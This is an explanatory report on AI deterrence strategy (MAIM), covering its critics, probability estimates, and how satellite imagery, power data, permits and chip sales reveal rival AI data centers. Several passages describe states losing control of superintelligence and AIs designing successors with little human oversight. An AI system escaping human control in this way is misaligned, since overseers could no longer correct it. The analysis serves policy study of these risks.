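# Data-center visibility and chip tracking in AI deterrence strategies

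## AI chips, data centers and the idea of deterrence

Some strategists argue that rival states, above all the United States and China, can deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They reason that training the most advanced AI takes very large data centers, which a rival can see from orbit and therefore sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), by an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, gave the idea its best-known form and its name, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). MAIM is a deterrence regime in which rivals respond to a state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The paper pairs it with tracking of AI chips, to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. Critics have raised several objections to the proposal, based on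 both computing hardware and deterrence theory.

### Chips and data centers

An AI chip is a specialized processor that developers use in large numbers to train and run advanced AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first built GPUs to render images, but they also suit AI because they do many simple calculations at once. Google designs an alternative, the TPU. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Compute is the computing power used to train a model and to run the finished model for users.

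Models have tended to improve as developers use more compute to build them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used to build a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. This correlation probably overstates the effect of compute a little, since the developers with the most hardware have usually also had strong engineers and newer methods. Still, the leading AI companies spend most of their money on compute, far more than on researchers or data.

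In a large training run, thousands of chips each work on a share of the calculation and exchange results at every step. Slow connections leave expensive chips idle, so developers pack them close together. Developers can spread a run over distant sites, but they must then pay for high-capacity links and engineer around the delays. Epoch AI, a research group that follows the AI industry, counts a building or group of buildings as one AI data center if it contains AI hardware and has a common owner or operator. As a rule of thumb, buildings in a group must be less than 10 kilometers apart. Developers may use the same site to run experiments, train new models and serve old ones to customers, so an observer cannot tell from its size alone how it is being used.

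The largest AI data centers use electricity on the scale of cities. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest in November 2026 was a site at New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with San Diego's average of about 800. That figure excludes cooling and other overheads, which Epoch assumes by default add 20 percent at the biggest cloud companies and 40 percent elsewhere. Epoch infers many of its figures from satellite images of cooling equipment and expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should pass 2,200 megawatts in 2028.

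Megawatts measure the electricity supply, so analysts also count computing capacity in H100 equivalents. One unit is the peak performance of a single H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The largest single site had roughly 100,000 units in the late summer of 2024. That record has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, and in May 2026 Meta's Prometheus site held it with about 760,000. Training runs are growing too, and Epoch AI projected in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that on current trends the largest could use around 2.5 million units within two years. Two American sites larger than that are due by January 2028.

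Rival countries have unequal data-center capacity. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks first by that measure. Most of the large sites that Epoch tracks are in the United States, so it has more sites exposed if deterrence relies on threats to data centers.

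### Deterrence, by denial and by punishment

Lawrence Freedman, in *Introduction* (2021), the opening chapter of a volume on deterrence, writes that A deters B when B holds back from a particular act because A has led B to expect more loss than gain from it. Deterrence therefore depends on what B believes, whatever A intends. It can fail because B is not paying attention or thinks A is bluffing, or because A does not notice what B is doing until it is too late. The idea began in criminology, where the philosopher Jeremy Bentham supposed that criminals weigh punishment against profit. States applied it to air raids in the 1930s, before they applied it to nuclear weapons.

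A state can deter in two ways. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as when a defender puts enough troops in an invader's path. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty for the act, such as economic sanctions or nuclear retaliation. In *Understanding Deterrence*, a chapter of the same volume, Michael Mazarr reports that most classic studies conclude that denial is more reliable. An attacker can't easily dismiss troops already in place, but a state that has promised punishment may lose its nerve. Throughout the Cold War, for example, strategists questioned whether an American president would sacrifice New York to defend Paris.

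Either kind of threat needs a red line, the activity that a state says or implies will trigger its response. Strategists also speak of an escalation ladder, a series of steps from mild to severe hostile action. Earlier writers had feared that any serious fighting between the superpowers would lead straight to total war. The ladder was a more optimistic picture, in which the two sides might stop partway. Freedman finds the earlier picture easier to imagine.

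Nuclear weapons put deterrence at the center of Western strategy. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic device in 1949, many people assumed that a balance of terror would keep the peace. In the mid-1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, showed that it might not, because a well-designed first strike could destroy the weapons the other side needed to retaliate. Each superpower therefore wanted a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb such an attack and still hit back, which submarines carrying ballistic missiles eventually provided. The result was mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which a nuclear exchange would be catastrophic for both sides and neither could win. The superpowers protected this shared vulnerability with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited the defenses that might have let one of them hope to strike first and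 survive.

Leaders who doubt that deterrence will hold may consider striking first. Strategists and lawyers distinguish pre-emptive attacks from preventive ones. A pre-emptive attack forestalls an assault that the attacker believes is imminent; the usual example is Israel's strike on Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War in 1967. A preventive attack addresses a more distant danger, which the attacker would rather fight now than later, often because the other side is close to acquiring a powerful new weapon. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive. International law accepts a truly pre-emptive attack as self-defense, but usually not a preventive one.

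Sabotage of a rival's training run would normally count as preventive, and Hendrycks and colleagues use that word. They note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. These examples are decent evidence that a looming shift in power makes people contemplate such attacks, but weaker evidence that states carry them out, since nobody launched either attack and both countries went on to build nuclear arsenals.

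### Seven conditions

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of frontier AI, turned the theory into a checklist in April 2025. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), deterrence succeeds when:

1. The deterred state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the red line.
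3. The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The deterrer's capability to carry out its threat is credible.
5. The deterrer's will to carry it out is credible.
6. The threatened cost outweighs the net gain from the action.
7. The deterred state is sufficiently responsive to costs and benefits.

Abecassis illustrates the framework with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The United States, often with allies, is the deterrer, and China is the deterred party. The unwanted action is a large-scale attack, and the implicit red line is the start of one. The threat includes possible military intervention and severe economic consequences.

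Deterrence of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan looks strong on some of these conditions and shaky on others. An invasion would be an unmistakable attack, and China would struggle to assemble the fleet unseen. The American threat is less clear, because under its policy of "strategic ambiguity" Washington declines to say outright whether it would fight. American forces make the capability plausible, but will is harder to establish. Beijing may wonder whether the United States would accept war with a nuclear power over an island that is not its own, the same question once asked about defending Paris. Deterrence also requires China's leaders to weigh the consequences of invading and expect the harm to outweigh the value they put on Taiwan. Even a clear line can be evaded through what strategists call salami slicing, in which a state advances by steps too small for any one of them to justify a major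 response.

Much of the checklist restates older work. Mazarr reduces hundreds of studies to three conditions: the strength of the aggressor's motivation, the clarity of the defender's demand and threat, and the aggressor's belief in the defender's capability and will. Monitoring is not a separate condition, presumably because an army crossing a border is hard to miss. With AI, the forbidden act may be a computation inside a building that also serves ordinary customers, so a deterrer can no longer take detection for granted.

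Many aggressors act out of fear rather than greed, and deterrence theory allows for this. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders believed they faced national ruin otherwise, and they convinced themselves they could win. A state that thinks this way may be almost impossible to deter, and more threats can confirm its fears. Mazarr therefore recommends pairing threats with reassurance, so that holding back looks safer than acting.

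### From a call for airstrikes to MAIM

The idea of backing limits on AI with military force reached a wide audience on March 29, 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published an article in TIME. An open letter had just asked AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He expected superhuman AI, built under anything like current conditions, to kill everyone on Earth. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and a ceiling on training compute that would fall as methods improved. Governments would track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large GPU cluster, member countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

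Some readers took this as a call to use nuclear weapons, which Yudkowsky denied in a note two days later. He had meant that the allies should strike with conventional weapons even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation. He wanted them to announce this well in advance, because he thought unclear warnings had helped start both world wars. He conceded that attacking a state over a treaty it never signed would be extraordinary, and cited the Osirak raid as a precedent. He did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

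*Superintelligence Strategy* followed in March 2025, from authors closer to government and industry. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, Dan Hendrycks was director of the center, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. MIRI treats Yudkowsky's article as the forerunner of the paper's proposal, MAIM. Both depend on the assumption that outsiders can observe AI progress at some stage and interrupt it in time to stop smarter-than-human AI from appearing.

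The two proposals differ over who makes the threat and why. Yudkowsky wanted a coalition to enforce a common ban. Under MAIM, each power threatens its rivals to protect its own survival, and no treaty is needed first. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger the pause, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. That objection applies less to Yudkowsky's moratorium, which was backed by the threat of airstrikes. They also reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, had suggested. They argue that China would notice such a project and respond.

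Superintelligence Strategy combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. The deterrence part, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), applies to the great powers, on the reasoning that no state will let a rival gain, or lose control of, an AI that threatens its survival. Nonproliferation would keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorist groups and small pariah states, which the paper calls rogue actors and considers too unpredictable to deter. Governments would track AI chips and stop smugglers, developers would protect their model weights from theft, and AI companies would build in safeguards against malicious use.

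Competitiveness covers how a state should strengthen itself in the meantime, including by adopting AI in its armed forces, writing laws for AI agents, cushioning the effects of automation on workers, and making advanced chips at home. Taiwan is central to the production of AI chips, so if deterrence failed there, the United States could lose much of its supply.

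## The argument that rivals will sabotage a bid for superintelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues build their case for MAIM in four steps:

1. If one state alone had superintelligence, its rivals' survival would be in danger, whether or not that state kept control of the AI.
2. The rivals will recognize the danger in time to act.
3. They will sabotage the project rather than wait.
4. The leading state will expect sabotage and hold back.

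The first step combines two dangers. A state that kept control of its AI could use it to invent weapons that nobody else could match. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics by Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja from September 2025, gives advanced missile defenses and highly destructive cyberweapons as examples. Hendrycks and Khoja worried more about the pace of invention, since the state could field new weapons before others had countered the previous ones. A state that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone, including itself. Rivals who doubt that anyone can control superintelligence therefore have as much reason to stop the project as rivals who expect its owner to keep control.

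### How a small lead could grow

If AI kept improving at its usual pace, a state a few months behind could probably tolerate the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a much larger gap to open through an "intelligence recursion", by which they mean fully autonomous AI research, where many AIs design the next generation of AI rather than only assisting people.

The example in "Superintelligence Strategy" begins with a single AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the human pace. Its developer copies it 10,000 times, which provides as much labor as a million human researchers. Research would speed up by much less than the increase in labor, because the AIs would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. But even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into one year.

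The same arithmetic applies to the gap between countries. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States. Suppose the leader starts a recursion and speeds up tenfold while the follower continues at the old rate. When the follower reaches the leader's starting point six months later, the leader has made five years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the follower then starts its own recursion at the same speed, it will stay behind by that same amount of progress.

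Hendrycks and Khoja also consider a recursion a plausible way to lose control, since AIs would design their successors with very little human oversight, and they would make it a red line. They note that most leading AI companies are planning for one, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, has written that it could turn a temporary lead into a durable advantage. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the early stages were arguably already visible, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. Nobody yet knows how large the speedup would be or how soon it would level off.

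### A prediction and a recommendation

MAIM can refer to the descriptive claim that states will sabotage rivals' bids for superintelligence, or to the normative claim that states should preserve this arrangement by keeping their own AI projects open to sabotage, because an unrestrained race would be worse. Hendrycks and colleagues make both claims, calling MAIM the default and recommending ways to maintain it.

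Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurred the line between its prediction and its recommendation. In a comment beneath their article, a reader defending MAIM conceded that the paper could have been clearer, but offered a distinction. The reader said that the prediction follows from how exposed large data centers are today, and that the recommendation concerns what to do if that changes, for example because developers learn to train AI on scattered hardware. States that prefer mutual vulnerability might then agree to keep their computing power centralized anyway.

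If states sabotaged each other's projects and the attacks led to nuclear war, the prediction would be right but the recommendation would look terrible. The reverse is also possible, if a standoff would be safer than a race but governments never notice the danger that is supposed to produce the standoff.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend the recommendation partly on moral grounds. Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the coercion comes from the state seeking total dominance, and that a rival who disrupts its project acts in self-defense. The argument is strongest when the project's purpose is clear. A company training a commercial model may look the same from abroad, and its government may sincerely regard an attack on the company as unprovoked.

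### Delaney's estimate

In December 2025 Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, put numbers on the prediction. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, assumed that the United States leads and that China considers sabotage, and gave three probabilities:

- 70 percent that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney defines this as the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China as a great power.
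- 60 percent that China, if it expects this, will carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months.
- 60 percent that the United States will then back down rather than risk a third world war.

Multiplying the three probabilities (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about 25 percent. Delaney describes this as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, and quite possibly much longer.

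The 25 percent figure requires more than that description suggests, because the six-month delay is already part of the second probability. The chance that China feels threatened and causes the delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. The last 60 percent is the chance that Washington then gives way. If the United States lost half a year to sabotage and then resumed the race, that outcome would count toward the 42 percent but not the 25 percent. Pure deterrence is also hard to fit into this calculation, because if Washington never raced for fear of sabotage, there would be no attack to cause a delay. Delaney mentions this possibility but doesn't assign it a probability.

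The probabilities are Delaney's own judgments after reading MAIM's defenders and critics. The 70 percent is based on Delaney's view that China will understand AI much better in the coming years, though its establishment may not take talk of total dominance seriously. Delaney finds the strategic case for sabotage strong but thinks leaders would struggle, psychologically and institutionally, to begin it. For the last figure, Delaney assumes that a determined China could do real damage without nuclear weapons and that Americans would badly want to avoid a major war.

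Changing one estimate has a limited effect. If China were certain to feel threatened, the result would rise from 25 to 36 percent. Certainty about either of the other two steps would raise it to 42 percent, and halving any one of the three estimates would lower it to about 13 percent. In practice, the estimates would probably change together. If the United States were only 40 percent likely to back down, the result would be 17 percent, but China should then also be warier of attacking. Lowering the chance of an attack to 50 percent brings the result to 14 percent.

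### Would a lead bring dominance?

The argument's first step assumes that sole possession of superintelligence would bring what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power indefinitely. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would confer this advantage, because followers might stay close behind, as China had done since 2022, or steal the leader's model weights. Followers' nuclear forces might also survive anything the leader invented.

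MAIM's defenders accept that rivals would have less reason to attack if the gap were sure to stay small, but they reply that a recursion could make it large very quickly. Mazarr disagrees in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written in early 2026, and expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps and to arrive in some fields well before others. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries and factories would have to make the products, which could take years. This argument is persuasive for missile defenses or drone fleets, but less so for cyberattacks, which need no factory. A state that feared for its command systems might not be much reassured by gradual progress in other fields.

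Theft would help a follower keep up, but the follower would also need chips to run what it stole. Delaney points out that China's shortage of computing power might leave it uncompetitive even with the same models. In the recursion example, a state that stole the AI researcher but could run only 1,000 copies would have a tenth of the leader's workforce. In the comment defending MAIM, theft counts as a kind of maiming because it narrows the gap between states. That stretches the term, since theft speeds up the follower without stopping the leader. Theft also does nothing to prevent loss of control, and it leaves two states running an AI that neither may understand.

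Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to dominance through AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises on careers, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that the stakes of the AI competition depend on whether nuclear deterrence survives. If it does, they said, even a state far ahead in AI will have trouble imposing its will on a nuclear-armed rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks deterrence will not survive. LawAI, a legal research institute, summarizes his claim as being that superintelligent AI would find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

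LawAI is unsure that this would work, and Delaney is more doubtful. A state can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and an attack on the missiles themselves would probably miss some. Dozens of warheads might survive, and the attacker would have to expect them to hit its cities. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon believes countermeasures could work even against superintelligence. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the American think tank CSIS, applies the same reasoning to the United States and concludes that China's pursuit of AI dominance "is not an existential threat." China has less cause for confidence because its arsenal is smaller.

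Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. The analogy is a good reason to avoid certainty, but it does not support any particular prediction. On present evidence, the claim that a lead would bring total dominance is speculative, and the known methods of hiding and protecting nuclear weapons count against it.

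The argument for sabotage can hold even if superintelligence would not let one state disarm another. A government may still attack because it mistakenly believes dominance is possible. The danger of losing control of superintelligence would also remain.

### Would governments see the threat in time?

A government would need great confidence in an unfamiliar theory to risk war over a rival's AI project. Wildeford and Delaney observe that everyone now treats AI training as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. Leaders would have to reverse that view while the evidence was still ambiguous. Delaney adds that influential figures in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could be caught by surprise, because its spies might report American progress accurately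 but misjudge what it meant.

The argument also depends on how quickly AI advances. A very fast advance could be over before rivals understood it, while a slow one might never produce a decisive lead. Delaney thinks rivals would probably have time to respond if the transition took months to years.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology, and cyber commands prepare attacks on it, even when the stakes are low. Many American security analysts already know the case for worrying about superintelligence, and it would be rash to assume that Chinese analysts do not. They also argue that norms can change, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. These points make it likely that states will prepare sabotage. But political leaders would have to order it against a nuclear power, and well-informed analysts may not be able to persuade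 them.

The reports since then are mixed. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that most accounts of official Chinese thinking described a gradual contest, in which spreading AI through the economy mattered as much as having the best model. Neither government seemed to expect a moment of strategic defeat. But in August the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, in which Jacob Stokes wrote that if China came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, the United States should consider strikes, including preventive ones, on the data centers involved. AGI usually means AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. The report is not government policy, but it shows that some strategists other than those who proposed MAIM now reason this way.

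Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But if one side's AIs were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, they think states might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, warns that such a change could come within weeks or months. The Cold War powers, by contrast, had years to develop a shared understanding of deterrence.

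Even a government that recognizes the threat might wait. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, judges the overall probability of war to be low. It finds a preventive attack relatively more likely from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. This counts against MAIM, which predicts attacks to prevent a monopoly. In *Import AI 430* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concluded from the paper that explaining powerful AI to leaders could make an attack more likely, because the danger of war grows if they believe in the technology.

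*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default, cites several precedents, including Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear research, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Of these three targets, only North Korea had nuclear weapons, and it had far fewer than China or the United States has now.

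A rival might also hold off on sabotage if it trusted the leader not to exploit its advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja rule this out, saying that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American promises. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether the United States could earn that trust. Earning it would be hard, because a government that had become vastly more powerful might not keep its earlier promises, and the people in charge could change. But rivals will be unsure whether dominance is possible, whether the United States is about to achieve it, and whether it would use that dominance to destroy them. Given these doubts, partial reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking.

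### An earlier case against racing

Shortly before MAIM appeared, *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argued that a race to superintelligence would invite attack. The paper opposes proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" but accepts, for the sake of argument, their assumptions that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and act to survive. On those assumptions, China or Russia would see the American project as an existential threat.

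The United States could then avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways, all of which Katzke and Futerman consider inadequate. First, its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. Second, it might keep the project secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Third, its rivals might think they could win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time to spare for safety. Spying adds to the leader's problems, because rivals will keep pace if they can steal its research and may decide to attack if they can't. A winner would still have to control its AI and prevent the few people who ran it from dominating their own country.

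Many people treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma. Each side prefers to hold back if the other will, and races only out of fear that the other is racing. They give illustrative payoffs, shown here for one of the two states:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
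| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average to a state, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, about 11 percent. A state could have serious doubts about its rival and still do best by holding back, so checks on an agreement would not have to be perfect.

The conclusion depends on how much a state gains by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, racing would be better at every value of *p*, and the two sides would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. The payoff is higher if the decisive advantage is real. The risks of war, lost control and tyranny at home lower it, and Katzke and Futerman think they lower it a lot. Their low figure already allows for the chance that a rival attacks, so their case for restraint depends partly on the same danger as MAIM.

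Katzke and Futerman disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about what should come first. Katzke and Futerman think that once leaders understand the dangers, verification can build enough trust for an agreement, with little need for enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja want the capacity for sabotage in place first, and see it as a path toward agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which presents a later formal model, also finds that a moratorium can serve a state's self-interest, depending on the states' capacities, the size of the winner's advantage and the degree of uncertainty. The paper describes the room for a moratorium as limited at present, but points to signs that this is beginning to change.

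## What a state can see of a rival's data centers

Sabotage and an agreed halt both require each state to know what the other is building. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says visibility is probably high now, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change.

Governments can photograph buildings from orbit, measure heat, study electricity supplies, read public records, count chip sales and spy on companies. Most of the published evidence comes from researchers who use commercial images and open documents. Intelligence agencies have better sensors and can also steal information, so they probably see more than these researchers do.

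### Buildings and cooling equipment

The chips in an AI data center turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and most of the equipment that removes it stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation. Analysts count the cooling units and fans, then use manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat the units can remove. After allowing for heat from other equipment, the analysts can estimate the site's IT power, which is the electricity available to its computing hardware.

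Judging by the specifications, such an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. Epoch's estimates have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values it could find, though Epoch adjusted its model partly to fit those values. Misidentifying equipment can cause bigger errors. Epoch once calculated 1,500 MW for a building at Microsoft's Wisconsin site, an implausible amount for a building of that size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

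Repeated images show how fast a site is growing. Workers began clearing land for Colossus 2 in Memphis in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. By September they had installed 121 chillers, enough to support about 200 MW, and by June 2026 the site had an estimated 946 MW of IT power. A third building, half roofed at the time, should help bring the total to about 1,530 MW in early 2027. A rival watching from orbit would have had months of notice before each expansion.

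Analysts can follow Chinese sites in the same way. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses small signs such as water vapor above the cooling towers, parked cars and colored smears on the fans to judge when each building at the Inner Mongolia site began operating. The smears show that a fan is turning, because a satellite camera records different colors a moment apart and the blades move in between. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with about 170 MW in total.

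Images can also expose false or premature announcements. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, describes one case in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In April 2025 Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the "steel structures" of its Ajman data center were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August, so the announcement was premature unless Khazna meant something unusual by "steel structures."

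FAS considers satellite images better for tracking known sites than for finding new ones, because a data hall can look like any other large building. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious outdoor cooling. Epoch AI often learns of a site from news reports, company statements or another database before looking for it in satellite images. On December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rest is probably not secret, since Epoch focuses on the largest sites and smaller ones attract less attention.

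### Heat and electricity

An ordinary photograph rarely shows how hard a finished site is running, but heat is a better indication. In December 2025 the satellite company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas, detailed enough to show its cooling systems and substations. But the owner uses the site to mine bitcoin, which gives off heat just as AI computing does. SatVu also has an interest in promoting its images, and FAS still lists thermal monitoring of AI data centers as a subject for future research.

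Electricity use has a similar weakness. Data centers draw a large, steady load, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern. The United States alone has 137 identified cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. A foreign government would also have to obtain the utilities' records through cooperation or theft.

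Some of the biggest sites hardly appear in those records. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists about 1,300 MW of generating capacity for Colossus 2, mainly from its own gas turbines and batteries, and shows a grid connection only for the older Colossus 1 nearby. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the developers of the largest campuses proposed in 2025 also plan to build their own off-grid power.

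Generating power on site makes a data center harder to find in grid data but easier to see from the air. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, where, according to FAS, its operator had permission for 15.

### Public records and chip sales

The law requires American companies to disclose a good deal about their data centers. Developers normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Epoch can check its other estimates against these permits. It counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. But permits describe plans, which can change. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025.

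Chinese records are patchier but still useful. A local government notice in September 2026 showed that another building at Horinger had passed a completion check. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American nonprofit SCSP, maps China's AI data centers and identifies the organizations behind them. The United States still reveals more, since its companies also report to investors. For example, SpaceX's filing for a stock market listing gave the number of chips at Colossus 2 and the power they use.

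A state can use sales records to count chips without finding the buildings that hold them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Further work could probably trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. That sets a rough and very high upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, since a million H100s would nearly match Colossus 2.

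A state that knows who owns chips may still not know who uses them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that China's physical stock of chips is fairly well understood, but its use of rented foreign chips is unknown. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot learn how China is using computing power without requiring something like identity checks on customers.

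### From megawatts to training compute

Colossus 2 illustrates how an analyst can estimate training compute from electricity use. In its filing, SpaceX described a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors using 210 MW. That is 1.91 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server. Epoch adds 14 percent for networking and other computing equipment, bringing the total to 2.18 kilowatts. Epoch puts each chip's peak speed at about 2.53 times that of an H100.

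| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 946 MW ÷ 2.18 kW | about 434,000 |
| Peak speed per chip | 2.53 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second | 5.0 × 10¹⁵ per second |
| Peak speed of the site | 434,000 × 5.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2.2 × 10²¹ per second |
| Length of the run | 100 days × 86,400 seconds | 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds |
| Training compute at 40 percent of peak | 2.2 × 10²¹ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 | 7.6 × 10²⁷ operations |

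The 40 percent figure is an assumption that allows for the time chips in a large run spend waiting for data. At 30 percent the total would be 5.7 × 10²⁷ operations, and at 50 percent 9.5 × 10²⁷. Applying Epoch's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4, to the 40 percent case gives a range from 5.4 × 10²⁷ to 1.1 × 10²⁸.

SpaceX's filing lists a total of at least 440,000 chips, close to the 434,000 in the table. This is a weak test of the method because Epoch derived its 946 MW figure largely from the same filing. The visible cooling equipment provides a fairer test. Epoch calculates that it could support about 850 MW, or about 390,000 chips at 2.18 kilowatts each. An observer who had only images and guessed the chip type correctly would therefore have underestimated the total by about 11 percent.

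Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals for international agreements that would cap the compute in a training run, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the assumed rate, Colossus 2 would reach the highest cap in about 13 days, and Huawei's Horinger site would reach it in about six months. A rival whose estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.4 could still conclude that Colossus 2 could break any of these limits.

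### Who is using the chips

The calculation assumes that a single run occupies the whole site for 100 days, but several companies share Colossus 2. Epoch lists three users: SpaceX's own AI business, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes coding software. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that Cursor trained part of its Composer model there, and that the startup Reflection AI signed up for chips in June 2026.

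A data center can change users without looking any different. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, which SpaceX continued to own. Satellite images from before and after would have shown much the same buildings and fans. The user may even be in another country, since customers can reach many of these machines remotely, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes.

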